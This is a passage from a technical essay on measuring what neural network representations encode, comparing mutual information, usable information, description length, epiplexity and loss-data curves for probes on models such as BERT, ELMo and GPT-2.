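They also searched trained models for different prompts that produce the same vector. They found none among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs. In the first layer of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the closest pair of vectors was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for counting two vectors as the same. They then recovered prompts from GPT-2, using the vectors for every position at one layer. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until the model produces the observed vector. It recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

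Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. That is true of the last token's vector. But a left-to-right model computes the vector for *walk* before it reads the words that follow, so this vector can't contain what those words would reveal about whether *walk* is a noun. ELMo's layer 0 also lacks information from the surrounding words, because it represents each word without context. Where the theorem does hold, it holds for untrained networks as well, because the proof starts from random weights. Trained and random networks then both keep all the information in their input, so mutual information can't explain the differences that Zhang and Bowman found between them.

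### What a perfect probe measures

Pimentel and colleagues replace control tasks with control functions, which change the representation and leave the labels alone. A control function $c$ might take the vector for *walk* in a particular sentence and return a fixed vector for the word *walk*, removing the context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

$$I(X;Y) - I(c(X);Y) = H(Y \mid c(X)) - H(Y \mid X).$$

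By the data-processing inequality, the gain can't be negative. Suppose now that the probes are perfect and that the control function keeps the identity of the word, $W$, and nothing else. By the theorem, $X$ can be replaced by $S$, and the gain becomes

$$I(S;Y) - I(W;Y) = I(S;Y \mid W),$$

which is the information that the rest of the sentence provides about the label once the word is known. The network has dropped out of the formula. If *walk* is a noun three times out of four and its context always settles which it is, the gain for *walk* is 0.81 bits for every network with distinct vectors, trained or not. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the representation. They go as far as to doubt whether probing makes sense as a scientific enterprise.

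Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity, if measured in cross-entropy, and the gain have nearly the same estimation error, so either can be used to choose a probe. They report that the two criteria agree closely across more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish, but the rank correlations are only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. These correlations are too low to show that the two criteria would pick the same probe, though they are similar to those Zhu and Rudzicz found between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion.

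### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless estimated the gain in practice, using multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages. They compared its vectors with two context-free controls. One was fastText, which gives each word a single vector learned from a large amount of text. The other was a one-hot vector, which only identifies the word. The results are from 2020 and cover one early model, but they show what happens when researchers estimate mutual information with real probes. The table gives results for six of the eleven languages, in bits per word.

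| Language | Uncertainty about part of speech: BERT | fastText | One-hot | Estimated gain over fastText, part of speech | Estimated gain over fastText, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
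| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

On part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the labels' entropy. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT was ahead in every language, with its largest lead, 12%, in English. Pimentel and colleagues took the part-of-speech results to mean that most words are barely ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes it a poor task for studying what a network does with context.

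The negative numbers can't be true gains. They arise because the estimate subtracts one probe's cross-entropy from another's, and each includes that probe's divergence $D$ from the true probabilities:

$$\text{estimated gain} = \text{true gain} + D_{\text{control}} - D_{\text{BERT}}.$$

The estimated gain is a difference between two lower bounds, so it can be higher or lower than the true gain. In Turkish, the estimate is −0.13 bits. Since the true gain is at least zero, the probe on BERT's vectors must have missed at least 0.13 bits more per word than the probe on fastText, apart from sampling error. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the finite training set, from which a probe on contextual vectors has to learn to extract what fastText provides directly. The size of the training set can't be the whole explanation, because the gain was negative in Finnish with 163,000 training words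 and positive in Marathi with 3,000, though the Marathi estimate comes from only 412 test words and may be far off.

A one-hot vector identifies the word, so in theory no other context-free vector can carry more information about the label. Yet the estimated uncertainty was lower with fastText than with one-hot vectors in all eleven languages, and in Tamil it was lower by more than one bit. This is probably because fastText gives similar words similar vectors, so a probe can apply what it learns about one word to others, whereas with one-hot vectors it must learn every word separately. The estimates thus measure, in part, how easy the vectors are to learn from. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that research on probing turn to ease of extraction, which they leave for others to define.

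### Observers with limited means

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, list three ways in which mutual information is unsuitable for judging representations. It does not account for how many examples an observer needs to discover a relationship, or how much computation the observer needs to use it. Because of the data-processing inequality, it is also at least as high for the raw data as for any representation, so by this measure there is never a reason to compute a representation.

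One remedy is to limit the observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. The family must allow the observer to ignore the input, so that extra input never hurts. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected surprisal that any member of the family can achieve,

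$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y \mid X)\big],$$

and usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty that the input brings:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest expected surprisal without any input. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

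"A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints" uses encryption as its main example. Suppose someone intercepts messages encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose public key everyone knows, and wants to predict whether each message orders an attack. With unlimited computation, the interceptor could work out the private key from the public one and decrypt every message, so the encrypted text has the same mutual information with the label as the plain text. But a family of ordinary text classifiers can't predict the label from the encrypted text, so its usable information for that family is close to zero. If half the messages order an attack and the best classifier has a loss of 0.1 bits on the plain text, decryption raises the usable information from about 0 to 0.9 bits.

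A toy cipher lets us calculate everything exactly. The sender encrypts a one-bit message by flipping it if a random key bit is 1, and the observer sees both the cipher bit and the key bit.

| Cipher bit $a$ | Key bit $k$ | Message | $a + k - 2ak$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two bits together determine the message, so the mutual information is one bit. A linear probe can only add up weighted inputs. Any weight on the cipher bit that helps when the key is 0 does equal harm when the key is 1, so the best linear probe gives both messages a probability of one half, and the usable information is zero. Suppose a network computes the product $ak$ and appends it to the vector. The sum in the last column is linear in the three numbers and equals the message, so a linear probe can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero. The extra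 number raises the usable information to one bit without changing the mutual information.

The data-processing inequality doesn't apply because its proof fails at step 1. That step assumes the observer can compute the vector from the input, but a linear probe can't compute a product. The inequality does hold for any family of predictors that can run the network first and then apply any of its own members. Step 4 has the same weakness, because recovering a sentence from its vector takes a search that no ordinary probe performs. Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) write more cautiously in *Data Checklist* that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

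Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family isn't too complex, the error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ examples. When mutual information is high, well-known estimators of it either reach an upper limit or become extremely noisy. In practice, researchers estimate usable information by training one model with the input and one without it, then comparing their losses on test data. Zhang and colleagues did this for tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. For a small language model, the tweets contained 0.65 bits of usable information about the label, and the offensive words alone contained 0.56 bits.

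Under this definition, every answer depends on the family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) applies this to the question of whether two networks represent their inputs in the same way. It studies stitching, in which a small trained map connects the first part of one network to the last part of another, and shows that the resulting increase in loss measures the usable information that the second network's representation adds to the first's. The result depends on the direction, so a fair comparison needs two maps, one each way. It also depends on which maps are allowed, since two representations that look different under rigid maps may be identical under more flexible ones.

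For an observer with unlimited computing power, the no-gain theorem implies that all networks that give distinct inputs distinct vectors hold the same information, since each network's representation determines the input and therefore the other networks' representations. Almudévar and Ortega suggest that mapping a layer's output back to its input usually fails because layers lose information. For transformer language models, the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests instead that the information is still there but a simple map can't recover it.

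Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family, so it still doesn't measure how hard that predictor is to find. If the family contains a lookup table of words and their tags, the arbitrary tags of a control task are fully usable, no matter how many examples it takes to learn the table. Description length, in contrast, includes the bits needed to describe the table. A related measure to usable information, Bayesian mutual information, limits the observer's data.

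### Who pays for the network?

The codes of Alice and Bob give another answer to the no-gain theorem. Call the part of the network that turns sentences into representations the encoder, $f$. Suppose Bob has only the raw sentences $s_{1:n}$. Alice can first send him the encoder. He runs it on his sentences to obtain the representations, and she then sends the labels with the same code she would have used if he had had the representations from the start. For the shortest possible descriptions this means that

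$$L(y_{1:n} \mid s_{1:n}) \le L(f) + L(y_{1:n} \mid f(s_{1:n})) + \text{a constant}.$$

The representation can therefore shorten the description of the labels by at most about the length of the encoder. It saves bits because the encoder Bob receives is not counted in the description, not because it adds information about the sentences. Ordinary probing also does not count the network's weights, or the text and computation used to train them.

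The theorem and the codelengths can both be right because mutual information is an average per label, while the encoder's length stays the same however many labels there are. Divided by the number of labels $n$, the largest possible saving shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, in agreement with the theorem's conclusion that the representation adds nothing. Real networks are far from that limit. An encoder with 100 million weights of 16 bits each takes 1.6 billion bits, which puts the ceiling at about 1,700 bits for each labelled word in the training part of the Penn Treebank. Lowering the ceiling to a hundredth of a bit per label would take 160 billion labels.

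The bound is much tighter for an untrained network, because Alice can describe it with a short program and a random seed. Such a network can save Bob at most a few thousand bits compared with the best code based on the raw sentences. Voita and Titov found that a random layer saved 168,000 bits on parts of speech, which is consistent with the bound because they measured the saving against layer 0, not the raw sentences. Layer 0 gives Bob one word at a time, while the random layer mixes in the neighbouring words, which he would already have if he had the raw sentences. The bound also applies only to shortest descriptions. If a real probe predicts poorly from raw text, a random encoder may save it far more bits than it takes to describe the encoder.

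In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) turned this comparison into a method. They call a function helpful for a task exactly when the labels have a shorter description if Alice and Bob already share the function, and they estimate the lengths with and without it using the online code. They first tried the method on questions about computer-generated pictures, such as whether there are more cubes than spheres. As expected, adding the numbers of cubes and spheres to the input shortened the code for the answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that supposedly require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, marking the paragraphs that answered simpler subquestions also shortened the code. The marking helped a network trained from scratch more than the same network with pretrained weights, plausibly because those weights, which Bob also gets without adding to the code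 length, already provided some of the same help.

On this reading, "the network encodes part of speech" means that the network has already done some of the computation needed to identify parts of speech, so someone who receives its vectors needs fewer additional bits to specify them than someone who receives only the sentences. A short code from the representation isn't enough to support this claim, because the code from the raw input may be just as short. For example, if the label is whether a sentence has more than ten words, a trivial rule computes it from the sentence, and a network whose vectors preserve the length has added little. The claim needs a second codelength for comparison, from the raw words, from context-free vectors or from an untrained network, and the choice determines what can be attributed to the network.

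Giving Bob the encoder without counting its bits in the message length is reasonable when researchers want to understand an existing network, but not if that network was trained on the labels Alice has to send. A network fine-tuned on the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech labels could store many of them in its weights, and Bob would then receive much of the message along with the encoder. The labels used for probing therefore have to be new to the network.

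### Counting the rule and limiting the time

The free-encoder bound assumes that Bob has time to run whatever Alice sends him, while usable information limits the observer but leaves out the length of the predictor. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues combine the two in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider all programs $P$ that assign probabilities to labels given inputs and finish within a time limit $T$, and select the one with the shortest two-part description:

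$$P^* = \arg\min_P \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(Y \mid X)\big] \Big\},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ stand for the whole dataset. The length of the selected program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. The expected surprisal that remains is the time-bounded entropy. These are the two parts of a description length, but with programs in place of probes and an explicit limit on computation. Finzi and colleagues criticise usable information for limiting only the time needed to make a prediction, not the time needed to find the predictor. In their own estimates, training and prediction share a single budget.

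Cellular automata illustrate the difference. A row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, changes in steps, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The task is to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. The starting row fully determines the answer, so the mutual information between the two is as high as it can be under every rule. The researchers trained language models on three of the rules. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, with a short program and no remaining uncertainty. Under rule 30, they learned nothing, so the result was effectively random for them. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, which gave a high epiplexity and some remaining uncertainty.

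With rule 54, the length of the program also depended on the computing budget. Models that predicted the final row directly needed longer programs as the budget grew, probably because they learned more of the patterns that travel along the row and collide. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and both the epiplexity and the total description length fell abruptly. The rule itself is short, but applying it 48 times took more computation than the smaller models had.

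A representation can thus save Bob computation as well as bits. If he doesn't have time to run the encoder himself, the bound from the previous argument no longer applies, and the representation may shorten his description of the labels by much more than the encoder's length. For example, an encoder that only runs rule 54 for 48 steps would take a few lines of code, but if Bob lacked the time to run it, having its output would mean he no longer needed the long list of patterns.

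Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks, using two methods. The cruder one subtracts the final loss from the length of the online code. The other, requential coding, lets Alice send a trained network without sending its training data. Both players hold a student network, which learns from artificial examples drawn from a teacher network that only Alice has. Sending each example takes roughly as many bits as the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. Requential coding takes two to ten times as long to compute as the cruder method, but it gives an actual code for the student network. The cruder method usually gives estimates several times as large, although the two tend to rank similar datasets in the same order.

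Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to choose training data. They prefer data with high epiplexity, because a model that has to learn a long program may be able to reuse parts of it on other tasks. For a probe, low epiplexity is better, because a long program means that much computation is still needed to get the answer from the representation.

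## How much does the answer depend on the amount of data?

Alice sends a rule only once, but the number of bits she needs to correct its errors grows with the number of labels. A representation that needs a long rule can therefore do worse than another on 1,000 labels but better on 10,000. Anyone comparing two representations has to ask whether a dataset of a different size would have reversed the result.

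Whitney and colleagues study this with the loss-data curve, a graph of a probe's loss on new examples against the number of labels it has trained on. The staircase of the online code is a coarse version of the same graph. Write $L(i)$ for the expected loss, in bits per label, of a probe trained on $i$ labels. Validation accuracy, or the loss that goes with it, is a single point on the curve, $L(n)$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. Mutual information depends on the far right of the curve, because the loss of a sufficiently flexible probe approaches $H(Y \mid X)$ as the data grow. The online codelength is the area under the curve up to the dataset's size:

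$$L(0) + L(1) + \dots + L(n-1).$$

The ranking of two representations can change only if their loss curves cross. If one has lower loss at every dataset size, it also has a shorter codelength at every size, and its mutual information is at least as high as the other's.

### A secret parity

Whitney and colleagues construct a case in which the curves must cross. Each input is a string of, say, 100 random bits. The label is 1 if a fixed, secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. One representation is the raw input, and the other is a single bit, a noisy copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time.

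With the noisy copy, the best a probe can do is to trust the copy with 90% confidence. Each label then takes 0.47 bits, from the first to the last. (This ignores the few bits that a probe needs to learn the noise rate.)

With the raw input, every labelled example is an equation about the secret. If a new input is a combination of earlier ones, its label follows from theirs and takes no bits. Otherwise, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and takes one bit. This can happen only 100 times, because 100 independent equations are enough to solve for the secret. The labels therefore take 100 bits in total, nearly all of them for the first hundred or so examples. After 110 random examples, the chance that the secret is still undetermined is about one in a thousand.

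| Labels sent | Loss on the next label, noisy copy / raw input | Codelength so far, noisy copy / raw input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 / 1 | 23 / 50 |
| 150 | 0.47 / 0 | 70 / 100 |
| 213 | 0.47 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 / 0 | 469 / 100 |

The raw input has the lower loss from about 100 labels onwards, but its codelength isn't shorter until about 213, because codelength also includes its higher losses on the early labels. With 150 labels, the two measures therefore give opposite rankings. Mutual information is higher for the raw input at every dataset size, at 1 bit compared with 0.53.

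The example works only with a probe that can solve systems of equations. An ordinary neural network would almost certainly fail to find a secret spread over dozens of positions, and would still need about one bit to encode each label. Whether and where two curves cross therefore depends on the probe as well as on the representations.

### Reversals on real data

In 2020, Whitney and colleagues measured loss-data curves for three representations of the handwritten digits in MNIST: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a small network trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR10, and eight numbers from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each digit into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They also measured curves for predicting parts of speech from each of ELMo's three layers, using Voita and Titov's probe. A footnote uses nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) as the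 unit of information, and although the results tables don't state a unit, the choice doesn't affect the rankings.

| Representations | Labels | Loss | Codelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: CIFAR10 network / pixels / autoencoder | 60 | 0.88 / 1.54 / 0.70 | 123 / 147 / 94 |
| MNIST: CIFAR10 network / pixels / autoencoder | 31,936 | 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.13 | 2,165 / 5,002 / 4,898 |
| ELMo: layer 0 / layer 1 / layer 2 | 461 | 0.75 / 0.74 / 0.87 | 885 / 1,009 / 1,018 |
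| ELMo: layer 0 / layer 1 / layer 2 | 474,838 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.09 | 92,403 / 52,649 / 65,469 |

With 60 digits, the autoencoder is best by both measures. With 31,936, the CIFAR10 network is best and the autoencoder has the highest loss of the three. The autoencoder's eight numbers are easy to learn from, but they probably leave out detail that a well-trained probe could use. Its codelength is still slightly shorter than that of the pixels, because its loss was lower when there were few labels. If the difference in loss stayed at 0.03 per label, the pixels would have the shorter codelength after about 3,400 more labels.

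On ELMo, layer 0 has the shorter codelength at 461 labels, and layer 1 has the shorter codelength at 474,838. Layer 1 has the lower loss at both sizes, though only by 0.01 at 461 labels, whereas Whitney and colleagues write that the preferred representation changes under both measures on both tasks. At 461 labels, layer 1's loss is still nine times what it becomes with more labels, so no layer yet supports useful tagging.

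Reversals can also happen at much larger dataset sizes. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, compared probes on a pretrained image representation with a network trained from scratch on the pixels. On PatchCamelyon, a collection of medical images, the network trained from scratch overtook a linear probe on the representation after about 150,000 examples, so a comparison at 100,000 examples would have favored the representation.

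A small dataset can also reverse a ranking by chance, even if the true curves never cross. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested how much data it takes to distinguish BERT's vectors from those of GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They used a linear probe to predict the tense of a sentence. They could not reliably detect BERT's advantage with 1,024 test sentences, but they could with 4,096 and four times as many for training. A formula from learning theory had given an estimate of between 158,000 and 4.6 million training sentences for the same comparison, which is very conservative. Repeating the measurement on several random subsets, as Whitney and colleagues did at each size, is a less demanding way to check whether a crossing is real.

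### Fixing the target instead of the dataset

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix the quality of the predictions in advance and measure what it takes to get there. The user chooses a target loss $\varepsilon$. The sample complexity is the number of labels a probe needs to reach it:

$$n_\varepsilon = \min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The surplus description length is the number of bits spent above the target along the way:

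$$S_\varepsilon = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big).$$

(Whitney and colleagues start the sum at $i = 1$, which leaves out one term.) On the graph, the target is a horizontal line. The sample complexity is the point where the curve reaches the line, and the surplus is the area between the curve and the line. Neither depends on how many labels the researcher has, as long as there are enough for the curve to reach the line.

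If there isn't enough data to reach the target, the measured surplus is a lower bound, because the missing terms can't be negative. The measures can therefore return "not enough data", whereas accuracy and codelength always give a ranking. With 60 digits and a target of 0.1, all three MNIST representations need more than 60 labels, and the surplus is above 117 for the CIFAR10 network, 141 for the pixels and 88 for the autoencoder. With 31,936 digits, the CIFAR10 network reaches the target, with a surplus of 261 and a sample complexity of 3,395. The pixels also reach it, with a surplus of 1,837 and a sample complexity of 31,936. The autoencoder doesn't, and its surplus is above 1,705.

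Ranking these bounds like ordinary results would be a mistake, because the autoencoder's bound is the lowest of the three at 60 digits and lower than the pixels' surplus at 31,936, but its final surplus may be higher than both of the others. The sample complexities are also approximate, since each dataset was about 1.6 times as large as the one before. The pixels needed between 20,000 and 32,000 labels to reach the target.

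Stopping at the target also assumes that more data never makes a probe worse. Otherwise the loss could reach the target and rise above it again. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) examined learning curves for two dozen kinds of classifier on 72 tabular datasets. About 14% of the curves either got significantly worse at some point or broke the pattern of diminishing returns. The share was 28% for multilayer perceptrons and 5% for logistic regression, the same model as a linear probe. The test allows up to 5% false alarms, so the logistic regression result is little evidence of either problem in linear probes. For multilayer perceptrons, rescaling every input feature to the same mean and spread removed most of the problem, and Whitney and colleagues did this for MNIST. However, these curves measured error rates, and log loss may be less regular because it also penalises overconfidence.

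### What the target brings in

The target replaces one choice with another. In the parity example, it alone decides which representation wins.

| Target, bits per label | Noisy copy: surplus, labels needed | Raw input: surplus, labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits, none | 49 bits, 100 |
| 0.1 | unlimited, never reached | 90 bits, 103 |

The noisy copy meets a target of 0.5 before any training, but it never meets a target of 0.1, and its surplus over that lower target grows by 0.37 bits with each label.

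The surplus can also change sharply without any reversal. With a target of 0.1, it is 2,765 for ELMo's layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. Layer 2's surplus is more than twice as large, although its codelength is only 24% longer. Lowering the target increases the surplus by the size of the reduction for every label sent before the curve reached the old target. Layer 1 took about 238,000 labels to reach 0.1, so a target of 0.09 would raise its surplus by at least 2,400 and nearly double it. The surplus is therefore unstable when the target is close to the losses that the probes eventually reach, and it means little unless the target is stated.

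Whitney and colleagues recommend two ways to choose the target. In an application, it should come from the requirements. If an object detector is good enough at 80% accuracy and labels are expensive, the best representation is the one that gets a probe to 80% with the fewest labels. (Sample complexity works with accuracy as well as with log loss.) For research, they suggest training a large model on the raw input with the full dataset and using its validation loss as the target for every representation, which ensures that the target is attainable, at least from the raw input. But a larger dataset would give a better model and a lower target, so the size of the dataset still affects the target, though equally for every representation. Choosing a target is harder in research, because there is no requirement for how well a probe must predict parts of speech before a network counts as encoding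 them.

### Information for a learner with limited data

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) makes the dependence on data explicit. Pimentel's earlier no-gain theorem assumes an observer who knows the true probabilities. The Bayesian framework assumes one who has to learn them from data.

This observer, a Bayesian agent, holds two beliefs, one about how common each label is and one about how the label depends on the representation. It starts from a prior and updates both beliefs on a dataset $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

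$$I_\theta(X \to Y \mid d_N) = H_\theta(Y \mid d_N) - H_\theta(Y \mid X, d_N),$$

where each term is the agent's average surprisal at new labels, first without the representation and then with it. The surprisals come from the agent's beliefs, but the average is over what really happens. On the loss-data graph, this is the vertical distance, at $N$ labels, between the curve of a predictor that sees only earlier labels and the curve of the probe. Adding up these distances from 0 to $n-1$ labels gives the number of bits that the representation is expected to save Alice when she uses an online code, compared with an online code that ignores the representation. Bayesian mutual information is thus the rate at which the saving grows.

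Bayesian mutual information can be negative, because the agent can be wrong about what the representation means. Pimentel and Cotterell illustrate this with two independent variables. For example, suppose an agent believes that two independent fair coins tend to match. After seeing one coin, it assigns a probability of two-thirds to the other showing the same side. The coins match only half the time, so its average surprisal is 1.085 bits, compared with 1 bit if it had ignored the first coin. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.085 bits, although the agent's own beliefs imply a gain of 0.08 bits and the true mutual information is zero.

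Processing a representation can also help this agent. Suppose a label depends on how far a count lies above its average, and the agent doesn't know the average. If the representation has the average subtracted, the agent doesn't have to learn it, even though the subtraction adds nothing to the mutual information. Pimentel and Cotterell set the prior so that the Bayesian mutual information is zero when the agent has no data. With unlimited data, it approaches the true mutual information if the agent's family of beliefs contains the true distribution, and otherwise the usable information for that family.

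They measured the curves for parts of speech and dependency labels in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. For each language they used 50 dataset sizes, from a single word to the whole annotated corpus, and at each size they trained a probe of random depth and width on every representation. The representations were BERT, its variants RoBERTa and ALBERT, fastText, and random vectors, one for each word type.

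The random vectors identify each word as well as fastText does, so the two are equivalent for an observer with unlimited data. For parts of speech in English, their curves slowly approached each other, but the random vectors were far behind for most of the range. ALBERT made the information easiest to extract in English. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText at the available data sizes. The part-of-speech curves had nearly levelled off in every language but Marathi, while those for dependency labels were still rising, so a ranking on dependency labels is weak evidence of how the representations would compare on a larger corpus.

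With very little data, the BERT-type vectors had negative Bayesian mutual information for English dependency labels, while fastText's was positive. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that a probe with a weak prior easily overfits when it has few examples and many dimensions. Their approximation may have made this worse, because they used only the most probable set of weights. A full Bayesian agent averages its predictions over all plausible weights, which keeps its early predictions cautious. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) applies Bayesian mutual information to networks that process graphs, and also increases the size of the probing dataset step by step.

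### Does the surplus grow without limit?

Pimentel and Cotterell argue that their measure is better than description length and surplus description length because it converges as the data grow, while the other two go to infinity. Description length does go to infinity, since any remaining uncertainty adds bits with every label. Whether surplus description length does too depends on the baseline.

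Their argument concerns the surplus of the loss over the entropy, which is the lowest achievable loss. They show that for an ideal Bayesian learner whose beliefs can match the truth, this surplus equals the information the dataset gives the learner about its own weights. If a weight can take any real value, there is always more to learn about it, so the surplus never stops growing. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar identity for an ideal learner that reads documents on a fixed set of topics. Its excess loss on a new document equals the information the document adds about the topics.

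The surplus grows slowly. For a model with one weight, *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* gives a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits for Bayesian codes, where $n$ is the number of labels. The noise rate in the parity example is such a weight. Learning it takes about 4 bits by the time Alice has sent 213 labels, 10 bits by a million and 15 by a billion. The secret consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, so its surplus stops at 100 bits. For online codes that predict with a single best-fitting weight, the surplus can grow at a different rate when the model is wrong, and *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (2010) cites evidence that this makes them substantially worse at choosing between models.

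Setting the target slightly above the best loss removes the problem. For a probe with one weight, the excess loss after $n$ labels is about $0.72/n$ bits. The sum of these terms grows without limit, but the terms themselves soon become tiny. If the target is 0.01 bits above the best loss, the loss falls below it after about 72 labels, and the surplus stops growing at about 3 bits. Whitney and colleagues define the measure both with and without a target. They describe the version without one as bounded, which is wrong if the probe has continuous weights. The objection doesn't apply to the version they recommend and computed, which has a target.

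The target must be above the probe's eventual loss, which may be well above the entropy. For example, the linear probe on the toy cipher never gets below one bit per label, so with a target of 0.5 bits its surplus grows forever.

### One-off costs and running costs

Whitney and colleagues treat the dependence on dataset size as a defect, because they think a measure should describe the task and the representation, not the sample a researcher collected. They accept that accuracy may be the right measure if only a fixed set of data will ever exist, and mutual information if labels are free and unlimited. Li and colleagues, by contrast, consider data efficiency integral to what description length measures, since an online code is short only if the probe predicts well after few labels. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* likewise expects the length of the best program to grow with the dataset, because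 more data let a model find more intricate patterns.

The parity example supports the second view, with a qualification. The raw input requires 100 bits up front and none per label, while the noisy copy requires almost none up front and 0.47 bits per label. Ranking them by a single number requires a way to weigh the upfront bits against the bits per label. The number of labels sets that weighting, and a target loss sets a different one. Dependence on the number of labels is therefore part of what description length measures, but researchers usually aren't asking about one particular number of labels. Voita and Titov's ranking of ELMo's layers is for 950,028 labels, a number that comes from the Penn Treebank rather than from ELMo.

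Dividing by the uniform codelength doesn't remove the dependence on dataset size. In the parity example, the noisy copy's compression is 2.1 at every size, while the raw input's is 10 with 1,000 labels and 100 with 10,000. Compression ratios from datasets of different sizes, such as those that *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* uses to compare languages, can therefore differ even when the representations are equally good. A fairer comparison would cut every dataset to the size of the smallest. Computing the online code already involves training probes at a series of sizes, so researchers can publish the whole curve without training more probes, and readers can see whether the rankings change within the measured range.

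## Which probe should do the compressing?

A codelength also depends on the probe. Before Alice sends any labels, she and Bob agree on a family of probes, on a prior over the weights or a rule for the starting weights, and on a training method. A different choice changes the number of bits needed to send the same labels, even with the same representation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes this dependence in its definition of a dataset's complexity, which is the shortest codelength achievable with models from a stated class.

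Suppose a network represents each word by a single number, and 1,000 words lie evenly spaced between −1 and 1. The middle 500 are nouns, and the 250 at either end are verbs. A linear probe's probability for "noun" can only rise or fall steadily from one end to the other. Any slope that improves its predictions for the verbs at one end worsens them by at least as much for the verbs at the other, so the best linear probe gives every word a probability of one half, and the labels take 1,000 bits. A probe with two hidden units can mark both boundaries. With a code designed for such pairs of boundaries, Alice needs about 10 bits to place each boundary among the 1,000 words and one bit to say whether the nouns lie inside or outside, or about 21 bits in all. If the network also supplied the square of each number, a linear probe could do about as well, because nouns have small squares and verbs have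 large ones.

The training method affects codelength even when the architecture stays the same. Blier and Ollivier got different codelengths on CIFAR10 when they trained one type of image classifier with and without two common aids: altered copies of the training images and rescaling of the network's internal values. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, compared retraining after each block with continual training that keeps returning to earlier examples. Continual training did better relative to the computation it used, and the paper's descriptions of several image datasets were much shorter than any reported before.

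### Rescaling and rotating the representation

Dividing every number in a vector by ten loses no information, but it can change the codelength. Suppose Alice and Bob use the variational code, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight, and the probe needs a weight of about 2 on some component of the representation. If that component is divided by ten, the weight has to grow to about 20 to give the same predictions.

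| Component | Weight the probe needs | Bits for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times larger | 0.2, give or take 0.02 | 5.0 |
| Original size | 2, give or take 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Ten times smaller | 20, give or take 2 | 290 |

The prior makes a weight of 20 extremely improbable, so sending it takes many bits. In practice, training would produce a smaller weight and worse predictions, and the total would rise by less than 285 bits. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving every component the same spread before they train the probe, or by letting training adjust the width of the prior, as Hinton and van Camp did. But equalizing the spreads is also a choice, because it makes a component that barely varies count as much as one that varies a lot.

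Rotating the vectors can also change the codelength. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 components. Suppose one component alone separates nouns from verbs, and Alice encodes only the nonzero weights. She needs 10 bits to identify the weight and perhaps 8 for its value. A rotation can spread the same distinction evenly over all the components, and then even one bit per weight comes to 1,024 bits.

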